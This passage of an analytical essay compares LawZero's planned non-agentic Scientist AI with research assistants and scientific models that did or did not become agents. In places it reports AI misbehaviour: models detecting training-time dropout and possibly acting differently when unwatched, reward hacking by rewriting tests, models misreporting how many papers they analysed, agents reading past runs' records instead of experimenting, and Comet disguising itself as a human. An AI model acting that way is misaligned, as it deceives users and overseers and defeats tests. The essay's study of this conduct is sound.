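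LawZero has also run experiments on models that other organisations built and released for anyone to use. In a 2026 study listed on LawZero's *Research* page, Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues asked whether language models can detect interference with their own internal workings. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers disturbed only the activations for one sentence in a passage, leaving the words unchanged. They either set some activations to zero, as in a training technique called dropout, or added random amounts, known as Gaussian noise. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question about which sentence they had disturbed or which kind of disturbance they had used.

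They tested models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters (weights). All the models could easily detect the disturbance and find the right sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Guessing would find the right sentence in a ten-sentence passage 10% of the time.

Telling the two kinds of disturbance apart was harder, but the models could learn to do it from labelled examples in the prompt. One model, Qwen3-32B, showed some ability even without examples, and its accuracy improved as the disturbance got stronger. When the researchers gave it examples with the "dropout" and "noise" labels swapped, its accuracy fell. This suggests that it already associated each name with the right disturbance to some extent, because otherwise it should have learned the swapped labels as easily as the correct ones.

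This could matter for safety because developers use dropout in training but not when customers use the finished model. A model that could detect dropout would have a clue that it was in training, and rewording a test could not remove that clue. The model might then behave well in training and differently afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim to have observed it.

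There are good reasons to be cautious about drawing broader conclusions. The researchers disturbed only one sentence, so the model had normal sentences to compare it with, whereas dropout in real training affects the whole text. Many large language model developers have also stopped using dropout. And a model that can answer a direct question about a disturbance may never use that information unless asked.

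The study is useful evidence about how hard ordinary models may be to test, which is one of LawZero's reasons for wanting a different kind of system. It doesn't test that system, since none of the models learned from contextualised data or had LawZero's training objective.

LawZero's research page and funding announcements list no prototype of Scientist AI, no benchmark scores for it, and no customers or AI companies that have adopted it. LawZero's descriptions are consistent with an unfinished system. In July 2026 it said that NVIDIA's donation would help it train and evaluate "core components" of Scientist AI, and in September it still described the guardrails for other companies' models as something it expected to provide.

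It is not surprising that a group of about 40 people has not finished a system in a year or so. It is more significant that the group has not published a small-scale comparison, because one need not cost much. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token of text, by a common rule of thumb. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations, which a chip doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second could finish in about 83 hours. At US$2 an hour, that would cost less than US$200.

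LawZero could train one model of this size on ordinary text and another on contextualised text, then compare how well their probabilities match the facts. It may already have done this without publishing the results. If it hasn't, the obstacle is probably the method rather than computing power, because the 2026 paper describes contextualisation only as a set of requirements. A result from a small model might not hold for a large one, but it would be the first direct evidence on Bengio's claim that his approach gets more capability from the same data.

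### Will it arrive too late and cost too much?

Even if the method works, LawZero could finish a good predictor too late for it to matter. The leading companies are improving quickly and spend hundreds of times as much. By METR's measurements, the length of tasks that agents can complete had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. If that pace continued, it would grow 17-fold during a one-year delay. A predictor designed to match the agents of 2026 might then be far behind the agents in use when it was finished.

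Bengio replies that LawZero doesn't have to start from nothing, because Scientist AI can reuse the data and techniques behind current models. He is right about much of the work. LawZero can train a predictor with the same chips and text, and probably the same network designs. It can also learn from published research without paying for the failed experiments behind it. A small group that copies what works can often catch up for much less than the leaders spent.

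The text still has to go through contextualisation, which would add to the cost. Suppose a language model reads every token of the training text and writes about one new token for each. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so the conversion takes four per parameter for each original token, compared with six for training. If an 8-billion-parameter model prepared the data for a 70-billion-parameter predictor, the conversion would add

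(4 × 8) / (6 × 70) = 7.6%

to the cost of training. This would be easy to afford. But if working out who claimed what, and on what evidence, required a model as large as the predictor itself, the conversion would add 67%. LawZero would pay this once and could then use the converted text for many models.

Bengio's reply is less convincing about what LawZero can't reuse. LawZero's safety theorem doesn't cover pretrained models, on which others have already spent billions, and its training rules exclude outcome-based reinforcement learning, and with it some of the best techniques of the past two years. The computing power that Bengio expects a full agent to need would also cost far more than C$300 million.

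How much the lateness matters depends on what LawZero is trying to build. To replace agents, Scientist AI would have to be nearly as capable as they are. A guardrail could be useful even if it were somewhat less capable, because judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. A predictor doesn't need exceptional programming skill to recognise that deleting a hospital's records would be harmful, but it would need to be very good at analysing code to find a weakness that an agent had hidden in 10,000 lines. Bengio himself argues against small, simple monitors because they miss such weaknesses.

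The running cost also affects whether companies would adopt a guardrail. If a check with one set of explanations costs a tenth as much as the agent's step, and the predictor averages over five sets, checking every step adds 50% to the agent's cost. A predictor as expensive to run as the agent would add 500%. Companies could save money by checking only risky steps, but they would have to identify those steps first. A cheap predictor may miss the most dangerous mistakes, and one strong enough to catch them could cost more than most customers would pay.

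A slowdown in frontier AI development would help LawZero more than any saving of this kind. Bengio has called for one, and in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* he argues that action is most urgent on the computing power used to train the next generation of models. He wants a slowdown for public safety, but it would also give LawZero time to catch up. LawZero can't count on one, so it has changed its plans.

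### The shift to shorter-term goals

In the same November 2026 interview with CBS News, Bengio said that LawZero had redirected its research towards "shorter-term goals" that might make a difference sooner, because he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he had before. His reasons included the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at breaking into computer systems and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

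The new aim is to show that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't almost always lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get a high score and tries to hide it. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can encourage this because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving quickly while placing speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and the cleverest might tamper with them. He would prefer drivers who believe God is always watching and so see no point in hiding anything. These drivers still want to reach their destination, so they resemble a well-behaved agent more than a predictor with no goals. The comparison therefore fits LawZero's plan to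 build agents on top of its predictor.

Bengio did not say when the programme changed, which projects LawZero had postponed or how the change would affect the work that Canada and Germany had agreed to fund. The change could have come before their announcement in September, since LawZero was already citing recent incidents by then in which AI systems had crossed safety boundaries. He also did not say whether LawZero would now adapt existing models, which would be the natural way to get results quickly. He had already told 80,000 Hours that he thought this was worth doing even without the theorem's guarantee.

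LawZero could reach the shorter-term goal with its current resources. It could train one copy of an open model with ordinary rewards and another with its own method, then give both copies programming tasks that can be solved honestly or by cheating. If the first copy cheated on 20% of the tasks and the second on 1%, while both solved about the same number honestly, AI companies would have a practical reason to adopt the method. They would have little reason to if the second copy cheated less only because it solved far fewer tasks. Success would not show whether a system without goals can do an agent's work, because both copies would be agents.

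## Did research assistants that only answer questions stay that way?

LawZero has no customers yet, but several companies have sold something close to an oracle for years. Elicit and Consensus answer questions from scientific papers, OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions, and Perplexity answers general questions by searching the web. All four began with products that only searched and summarised. By the end of 2025 all four also had agents, although most of these still only gave the user a document.

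### Elicit's case for checking the steps

Elicit began at Ought, a research non-profit that wanted AI to help people reason. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising a system's outcomes, as in outcome-based reinforcement learning, with supervising its process, where developers judge whether each step is sensible.

Ought's example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They decide what kind of iron and which benefits they mean, then search for papers. For each paper, they check whether it studied similar people, whether it was a randomised trial or a review of such trials, and whether its risk of bias was acceptable. They discard the papers that fail and summarise the rest. If none remain, they relax the question and search again. A reader can trust the answer because each step makes sense, without waiting to see the iron's effects.

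Ought preferred this approach for two reasons. Many important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine policy over decades, don't produce results in time to train on. Training on outcomes also encourages reward hacking, which becomes dangerous as the system gets more capable.

The essay allows a system to break a task into steps by itself, as long as people can understand and check those steps, so it was not quite an argument against agents. Elicit's early product left little for the software to decide. Its founders had never promised to keep it that way, but they had committed to a process that people could inspect.

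Ought also expected commercial pressure to remove human-readable steps, whereas Gwern expected it to remove human approval. Training a whole system together can almost always improve its score on a single measure, but the separate parts then no longer have a clear meaning. Researchers in image recognition and language processing had started with carefully structured systems and abandoned them for the better scores. Ought hoped that better process-based systems would weaken the pressure, and that people would switch to them for high-stakes work if outcome-trained systems caused trouble.

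Elicit left Ought in September 2023 to raise money as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. It raised $9 million in a first round led by the investment firm Fifty Years, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising 9m in seed funding*. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and said that more than 400,000 researchers used it every month. That month it also launched automated reports, which ran a fixed sequence of searching, screening and extracting data and let users inspect and edit every step.

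A few weeks earlier, Elicit's *Against RL* had said reinforcement learning might be "an incredibly unsafe dead end" for building superintelligent systems. It objected that the method learns little from each example, makes a model's reasoning harder to read and encourages cheating. It proposed instead systems that consider what each piece of evidence justifies believing. For example, a person whose new product feature fails can learn a lot from that one case by working out whether the design, the execution or the idea was at fault, whereas reinforcement learning might need thousands of cases. The post cited Bengio's research as a related approach, so Elicit's reasoning was close to LawZero's only about two months before Elicit began building an agent.

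### How a deep research product works

OpenAI's deep research runs a model in a loop to produce its reports, although to the user it looks like a system that only answers questions. The model may first ask what the user means. It then plans what to look for, searches, and reads some of the results. If the question involves data, it can write and run a short program to analyse them. It chooses the next search based on what it has found, and can abandon an approach that isn't working. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes the report.

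Suppose someone asks such a system whether iron supplements reduce tiredness. A fixed tool might search once, take the ten most relevant papers and report that the results conflict. An agent could notice that the trials with positive results had recruited people with low iron stores, decide on its own to search for trials that measured those stores, and report that the benefit depends on a person's iron stores.

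OpenAI says it trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, which the grader could compare with the model's. Others were open-ended, and another model graded the report against a list of criteria. WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, worked on a similar principle. Ought placed it between the two kinds of supervision because it went through recognisable steps but learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

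Google's Deep Research, launched in December 2024, shows the user a plan to change or approve before it starts. It then searches on its own for several minutes, using each finding to choose the next search. Approving the plan gives the user some control over the scope but little over the searches that follow. An agent that chose between three options at each of 20 steps could take about 3.5 billion routes (3²⁰), all of them compatible with one approved plan.

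These products answer questions like an oracle, but they work as agents to produce the answers. The question-and-answer interface matters for safety because a report can't spend money or delete a file, and the reader decides what to do next. But the reader doesn't control which evidence the agent looked for or ignored. Reading the web also exposes the model to prompt injection, and a search query can reveal private information from the user's files.

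Sales of these products don't show that people want software to act for them. A customer who prefers deep research to a fixed search may only want better answers. That preference would support Gwern's claim that agents are better at inference.

When a model is trained on grades of its finished reports, a grader who sees only the report may reward one that claims to cover 100 papers even if the model opened only 30. Elicit has tried to sell a solution to this.

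### How Elicit became an agent

Elicit's co-founder Jungwon Byun said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that the company began rebuilding its product on "much more agentic infrastructure" in March or April 2025. It wanted the flexibility of the new models without losing the transparency of its fixed procedure. She said the decision felt late at the time but might have been slightly early.

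Elicit released the first version of its agent to paying customers in December 2025 (Elicit, 2025). The agent asks clarifying questions and then writes a program for the research in a small programming language that Elicit designed. The language's commands are research steps, such as screening a set of papers or extracting the same measurement from each. Ordinary code runs the program, so if it calls for a check on 10,000 documents, the software checks all 10,000, and the model can't stop early and report the work as finished. Byun said, for example, that document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document five.

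To illustrate why this matters, her co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described an informal test. The company asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity risk of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. The general-purpose models replied that they had not analysed all 100. The anecdote comes from a competitor and has no published data behind it, but one would expect this failure from training that rewards the finished report.

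Elicit can run every step and still get some wrong. If the screening model judges 95% of papers correctly, it will misjudge about 500 out of 10,000, but a user can look up each judgement and find the mistakes. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the models inside the system come largely from companies that train them on outcomes. Elicit therefore supervises the process around the models but hasn't changed how they learned.

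Much of Elicit's product has since moved into the agent. In August 2026 Elicit launched a fuller version of the agent that searches patents, regulatory databases, the web and a customer's own files, and produces slides and data analyses as well as reports. On 30 September Elicit added Routines, which run research on a schedule and email the results "with no active involvement" from the user. The same day, it began moving its original paper-search and data-extraction tools into the agent as skills it can call. Users can still open their old sessions, but they continue the work with the agent.

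One fixed procedure has survived at Elicit, which deliberately limits its Reports and Systematic Reviews to a set collection of papers and clinical trials, while the agent can search almost anywhere. In May 2026 Elicit updated Systematic Review to support PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting how such reviews were done. Scientists who have to explain to a journal why they included or excluded each study have good reason to want a procedure that doesn't change along the way.

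Elicit also sells access to its search, reports and reviews for use in other companies' software, so Claude or ChatGPT can request a cited answer from it. Elicit is still a tool when used this way, though an agent may be the one using it.

Elicit is doing reasonably well commercially. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from its April update to investors, reports agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies, or roughly six. The podcast later put the number at seven. It is less clear how much Elicit's wider audience has grown. An undated page, Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed*, says that more than 2 million researchers have used it, and the job site Simplify reports a more recent claim of 5 million. Both are probably cumulative totals, so neither can be compared with the 400,000 monthly users of 2025. Simplify puts Elicit's total funding at $31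 million, which is the sum of its 2023 and 2025 rounds. If that is right, investors haven't set a new valuation for the company since it released the agent.

In the investor update, Elicit also explains that careful reasoning is hard to sell because organisations like to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs," and it can take years to discover whether advice about a drug was good. Elicit chose health economics, which estimates whether a drug is worth its price, as its first main market for this kind of reasoning. The company doesn't have this difficulty with its own programming. Its internal system of coding agents makes 30 to 50 changes to its software each week, and its founders hope the system will eventually keep the company progressing while the staff are on holiday.

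Elicit's main evidence that its agent is better than the alternatives comes from its own test, BioDecisionBench, which measures how many of the important considerations an answer raises when giving advice on difficult decisions in drug development. Elicit scored 76.7%, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting. However, Elicit wrote in its release notes that "models are trained on BioDecisionBench". This may be loose wording, but if it is literally true, Elicit had the advantage over Claude of being trained on the test. The result also doesn't show whether tools helped, since Elicit didn't report a score for its own older, fixed procedure.

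### Consensus adds agents and keeps growing

Consensus took a simpler approach to reliability. A user asks a question, such as whether creatine supplements work, and the software finds relevant academic papers and summarises them. Bloomberg's *Consensus Nabs $11 Million to Build AI Search Engine for Academics* (2024) reported 400,000 monthly users, including students and doctors. Hagen's *Consensus raises $11.5M for AI research engine for scientific papers* reported that Union Square Ventures led the $11.5 million round. The company's chief executive, Eric Olson, told Verdict that "specialisation is our moat", meaning that its focus on research would protect it from larger rivals. That strategy did not require the software to leave the planning to people.

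By October 2025 Consensus had built a system of several agents that plans a search, reads the papers and combines the evidence, according to OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025). OpenAI supplied the underlying model, so it was promoting its own product as well as its customer's. Consensus then expanded beyond answering questions. Its job advertisement *Founding Account Executive* (2026) describes a workspace for finding gaps in research, writing manuscripts and reviewing other people's work.

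Consensus raised another $30 million in May 2026, when it reported more than 2.5 million monthly users, according to the business directory NeuronFeed. The advertisement a month later claimed more than 10 million users, presumably counting everyone who had ever signed up. Its monthly users grew about sixfold in 22 months.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the agents caused. At a steady growth rate, Consensus's audience would already have reached about 1.4 million by October 2025, more than three times its size in the summer of 2024. A monthly figure from around that date would show whether growth sped up afterwards. Without one, it is clear only that Consensus grew both before and after it added agents.

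### OpenEvidence and Perplexity

OpenEvidence has the strongest claim to success as a tool. It answers clinical questions with citations to medical journals, and its founders presented it as a response to there being more new research than any doctor can keep up with. Verified clinicians in the United States use it for free, and advertisers pay for it. The company raised money at a $1 billion valuation in February 2025, before it had an agent.

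In July 2025 OpenEvidence announced a $3.5 billion valuation and launched DeepConsult, an agent that reads and compares hundreds of studies for a doctor and returns a report. By the company's own count, clinicians were by then asking it about 8.5 million questions a month. That count reached about 18 million in December, and investors valued the company at $12 billion in January 2026.

DeepConsult may have contributed to the later growth, but the product seems to appeal to doctors mostly because it answers quickly. A doctor with a minute between appointments to check a dose can't wait for a long report. A tool also suits doctors because they have the training to judge its answers and the legal responsibility for acting on them. The usage figures are limited as evidence because doctors don't pay for the product. They show that doctors find the answers worth their time, but revenue reflects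 what drug companies and other advertisers will pay to reach them.

Perplexity went much further towards agents. It launched in December 2022 as an "answer engine" that searched the web and wrote a short answer with links to its sources. Its valuation rose from about $520 million in January 2024 to $9 billion that December. Some of its paid searches already broke a question into several steps, but the product mostly still just answered questions.

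Perplexity added its own deep research feature in February 2025. In July it released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can fill in forms, send emails and shop. Comet went beyond answering questions to acting on other people's websites. Amazon sued in November, alleging that Comet's assistant was entering customers' accounts and disguising itself as a human visitor. A service that only returned answers would not have faced this lawsuit. Perplexity argued that a user's assistant should have the same access as the user.

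Investors valued Perplexity at about $20 billion in September 2025, two months after Comet's launch. Its valuation had grown about 17-fold during 2024, then roughly doubled over the next nine months as the company became more agentic. Growth rates usually fall as companies get larger, so the slowdown isn't evidence that agents held it back. But Perplexity, like OpenEvidence, became valuable mainly by answering questions, and it was already valuable when it added agents.

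### Systems built as research agents

FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that Eric Schmidt helped fund, set out in 2023 to build an AI scientist and has always called its systems agents. Its work includes the most useful direct comparison between an agent and a fixed procedure.

In 2024 FutureHouse tested PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions by searching for papers, following their citations, and ranking and summarising the relevant passages. The test had 248 multiple-choice biology questions, each written so that the answer appeared in the full text of a paper but not in its abstract. People with postgraduate training in biology also took the test, and both they and PaperQA2 could decline to answer a question. FutureHouse therefore reported the share of correct answers among all questions and among those attempted.

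| | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% |
| Human experts | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The agent and the experts answered about the same number of questions correctly, but the agent made fewer mistakes because it declined to answer more often. FutureHouse also ran a version that carried out the same steps in a fixed order, and it was significantly less accurate. FutureHouse attributed the difference to the agent's ability to change its search terms and try again when it had found too little.

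Because the two versions had the same tools, this is better evidence for Gwern's claim about inference than any comparison of companies. It is still limited, because FutureHouse was testing its own design, the models date from 2024, and the questions required finding one obscure paper, which is the skill an agent adds. The two versions might do equally well at summarizing well-known trials.

In November 2025, FutureHouse created a company, Edison Scientific, to sell a more ambitious agent called Kosmos. In a single run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code to analyse data. Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate, but only about 58% of those that interpreted and combined findings. Customers therefore have to be most careful in checking the conclusions, which are also the hardest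 part of a long report to verify.

Edison raised $70 million in its first round, a month after it launched, which was more than either Elicit or Consensus had raised in its history. Investors were willing to fund an openly agentic research system, though Edison was also promising to make discoveries, which would be worth more than summarising them.

Research agents of this kind can attempt work that no literature tool could do. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent called Albert had to discover the rules of five invented worlds, where chemistry or genetics worked differently than on Earth. Each world had about five rules, and no paper contained them. Albert proposed hypotheses, chose experiments, ran them on simulated instruments and revised its ideas for up to 24 hours.

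With GPT-5.5 as its model, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash it found only two of those, but it found every relationship in a world designed to test causal reasoning. Neither model found more than three rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring was lenient, because ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. A model that solved a world in 40% of its runs would have a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three runs (1 − 0.6³).

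ARIA's second experiment gives some support to simpler designs. Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material while paying for each experiment. ARIA tried giving it the ability to write its own programs, a memory of strategies from earlier runs, or both. These additions helped surprisingly little, and writing code sometimes led the agent into long rounds of debugging. The result suggests that extra freedom helps only when a model can use it well, but it doesn't show that a tool would have done as well, because all the versions were agents.

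In early runs, some of the agents also looked through the records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA had to seal each run off from the others. Elicit's founders described general-purpose models that claimed to have done work they hadn't. A reader of the final report might never notice either of these problems with the process.

### Which companies grew as tools?

None of the four companies is a pure case of a tool that stayed a tool, and none clearly lost ground.

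| Company | First major agent feature | Evidence of growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Research agent, December 2025 | From 400,000 monthly users in February 2025 to agreements with about seven of the 20 largest drug companies in 2026 | Added agency and grew, though its later monthly audience is unknown |
| Consensus | Multi-agent research system, by October 2025 | 400,000 monthly users in 2024, more than 2.5 million in May 2026 | Added agency and grew |
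| OpenEvidence | DeepConsult, July 2025 | Valued at $1 billion in February 2025 and $12 billion in January 2026 | Stayed mainly a tool and grew |
| Perplexity | Deep research, February 2025, then the Comet browser | Valued at $520 million in January 2024 and about $20 billion in September 2025 | Grew as a tool, then added agency and kept growing |

All four companies have also survived. A research assistant that refused to add agents and ran out of customers would be much harder to find, so the absence of failures here is weak evidence that refusing is safe. It is also hard to know how these companies would have done without agents, because all four added them within about a year of one another. Improvements in the underlying models had made agents cheaper to build for everyone, and a company whose rivals had launched one had an obvious reason to follow.

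Competition from agents changed how these assistants do research more than it changed what they deliver. Elicit, Consensus and OpenEvidence can now plan their own research, but a scientist or doctor still receives a document and decides what to do with it. Perplexity is the only one whose agent routinely acts on the outside world. Its customers are mostly members of the public with everyday tasks to do, whereas a drug company that pays for an evidence review doesn't usually want the software to act on the conclusion.

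## How have specialised scientific models fared without agency?

All four research assistants had added agents by the end of 2025, but some of the most widely used AI models in science still don't take actions. Each turns one kind of input into one kind of prediction, such as a protein's shape or tomorrow's weather. Millions of researchers have used the protein models' results, and public weather services run AI forecasts alongside their older systems. These specialised models are the strongest candidate counterexamples to the prediction that agents will outcompete non-agentic AI.

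### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in a 2020 prediction contest, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 also accepts DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs, and predicts how they fit together with proteins. Neither model needs to take a series of actions, because the sequence contains most of what determines the shape.

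Measuring one protein structure often took a year or more of expensive work, according to *AlphaFold*, the team's own five-year review (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. The team says that producing as many by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years, which roughly assumes a year for each.

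More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database. Semafor's *Google's biology tool 'revolutionized science'* (2025) quotes one biologist as saying, "We use it for every project." Hassabis and colleagues also count more than 200,000 papers that used parts of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, but only about 35,000 that cited it. The counts presumably come from different kinds of search, since papers normally cite the methods they use.

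AlphaFold 2's predictions seem to have helped experimenters instead of replacing them. An independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab suggests that researchers who used the model submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that difference could be because productive laboratories adopted it sooner.

A database of finished predictions also goes out of date. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) compared the database's 20,504 full-length human structures with the June 2025 release of UniProt, the catalogue that had supplied the sequences. They found conflicts in 631 entries, or about 3%. Someone has to notice such changes and run the model again. This is a drawback of a system that never acts on its own, but an ordinary scheduled program could do the job.

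### Can predictions support a drug company?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, launched Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use models like AlphaFold to design medicines. In February 2026, Isomorphic described IsoDDE, a set of models that predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein, how tightly it binds and where else on the protein a drug might attach (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

In Isomorphic Labs' own tests, its IsoDDE model was considerably more accurate than AlphaFold 3. On the proteins and drug molecules least like those in the training data, IsoDDE succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3, according to a blog post by Dubach. For the fit between antibodies and their targets, Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, gives figures of about 76% for IsoDDE and 48% for AlphaFold 3. The company also claims that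 IsoDDE can predict binding strength better than physics-based simulations, which are slower and need an experimentally measured structure to start from. However, nobody has independently replicated these results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million from investors in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November, for a total of $7.7 billion. That is about 36 times the maximum that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, but less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* cites an earlier report that valued Isomorphic at roughly $50 billion.

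Isomorphic has not yet shown that its predictions lead to working medicines. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first aimed to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. By the May funding round, the target had moved to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). In November, according to NDTV, he declined to give a new date and said there would be more to announce in 2027. No regulator has approved an AI-designed drug from any company. The $7.7 billion is therefore good evidence that investors believe in the approach, but it does not show that the approach works.

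### Weather forecasts

Traditional weather models predict how the atmosphere will change by solving equations from physics. Newer AI models learn how it changes from past records. They take current conditions around the world, including temperature and wind, and predict the same quantities a few hours later. For longer forecasts, the software uses each prediction as the next input. If one step covers six hours, a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

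This loop resembles an agent's scaffold, but the model only repeats the same prediction task 40 times, without choosing between actions or working towards a goal. Its forecasts also don't affect the atmosphere, so it would learn nothing by acting.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast was one of several early AI weather models that matched or beat physics-based ones, according to Lang and Magnusson in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to its member states, then built its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The first version went into regular service in February 2025.

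ECMWF's checks show that AIFS is a clear but uneven improvement over its physics-based system. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower. Rain forecasts are about 10% better, so a five-day rain forecast from AIFS is about as good as the older system's forecast for four to four and a half days. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to underestimate their strength. That is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast, and a good reason to keep the physics-based system running.

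The first AI weather models also produced forecasts that were too smooth. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by averaging the possibilities. If a storm is equally likely to drop 40 mm of rain on a town or to miss it, the best single forecast by this measure is 20 mm, even though neither outcome would bring that amount. AIFS ENS, which ECMWF introduced in July 2025, instead produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

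Forecasters judge such a set with the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

score = (average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of forecasts)

If every forecast in the set is 20 mm, the score is 20 whether or not the storm hits. If half the forecasts are 0 mm and half are 40 mm, the average distance to the outcome is still 20, but the average distance between pairs of forecasts is also 20, so the score falls to 10. Forecasts that express the real uncertainty therefore score better, and calculating the score requires only a record of the actual weather. By this score, AIFS ENS beat ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts for surface temperature between August 2025 and February 2026.

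These models need little computing power or energy to run, which has also helped them spread. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics chip. The single-forecast version uses about 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based model, according to ECMWF (2025). In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has put its own AI models into service. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one of them makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's main physics-based model. These figures exclude the energy used in training.

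Adoption has continued in 2026. ECMWF is working with 17 national weather services to bring AI models into their daily forecasting, according to its *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*. In May it announced AIFS forecasts of waves and snow cover, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026), and by December it had experimental forecasts reaching six weeks ahead.

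AI weather models still depend on the conventional forecasting systems they outperform. Most learned from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model, and they start each forecast from a similar estimate of current conditions. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a method ECMWF is testing to forecast directly from observations.

### Why these models had little reason to become agents

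None of these comparisons includes an agent. AIFS beat a physics-based model that also only made predictions, and IsoDDE beat AlphaFold 3. The results show that learned predictors can outperform older methods, but they don't measure whether customers prefer tools to agents.

Gwern's economic argument also has little force within a single prediction. The argument is that people slow a machine down when they have to approve its steps, but nobody approves anything during the minute that AIFS ENS takes to run. People use a model's prediction afterwards to decide whether to issue a flood warning or make a molecule in the laboratory. If there is pressure to save their time, developers can change the software that uses the prediction and leave the predictor as it is.

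Even there, the time saved may be small. In drug development, as in Gwern's example, the trials take years no matter how quickly people review the candidates. A coding agent's customer, by contrast, may use the result the same afternoon.

General-purpose tools are in a very different position from specialised scientific models, because someone who asks a chatbot how to organise a trip could hand the whole job to an agent. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about whether people will keep using chatbots that leave the work to them.

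The success of specialised models is better evidence against Gwern's claim about intelligence, that systems which act will also be better at inference. AlphaFold and AIFS reached the top of their fields by learning from existing records. But those records were unusually good because scientists had already spent decades gathering them, by measuring proteins and the atmosphere. A system that can run its own experiments might still do better in a field without such data.

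Gwern's proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool still holds, since an agent can run AlphaFold and report the result. But any advantage the agent has must come from what it does besides running AlphaFold.

### Agents that use the predictors

Isomorphic Labs already combines its predictive models with proprietary agents that reason about complex biological systems, according to its November 2026 funding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company did not explain how much these agents decide for themselves.

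A Chinese news report on IsoDDE, 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), summarises an article by Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, in a promotional tone. A conventional search tests between 100,000 and a billion stored compounds, out of perhaps 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. IsoDDE instead generates candidates, predicts their properties and refines them over several days without a person directing each round.

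This process pursues a goal through many steps by itself, so it is closer to an agent than AlphaFold. Its ability to act is still very limited, because it outputs a list of molecules that scientists have to make and test. Isomorphic's case suggests that companies face pressure to make their systems more agentic once they sell finished designs instead of single predictions. It is only partly an example of a tool losing to an agent, since the predictors are still central to the product.

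ECMWF is making it easier for other people's agents to use its forecasts. It has written "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts that explain how to find, download and plot the data. *From question to forecast* (Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino, 2026) describes the test behind them. ECMWF asked an agent without the skills to plot the temperature over Italy for the next seven days, using seven datasets from six providers, and repeated the task ten times. It logged 27 obstacles, 19 of which involved software tools or documentation. The agent spent far longer finding the right program and web page than working with the data.

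In this arrangement the agent retrieves a forecast that ECMWF has already made. This saves the user from learning how the data services work, which helps a beginner somewhat but is of very little use to a professional forecaster who already has a script to retrieve the data.

### Who earns the money?

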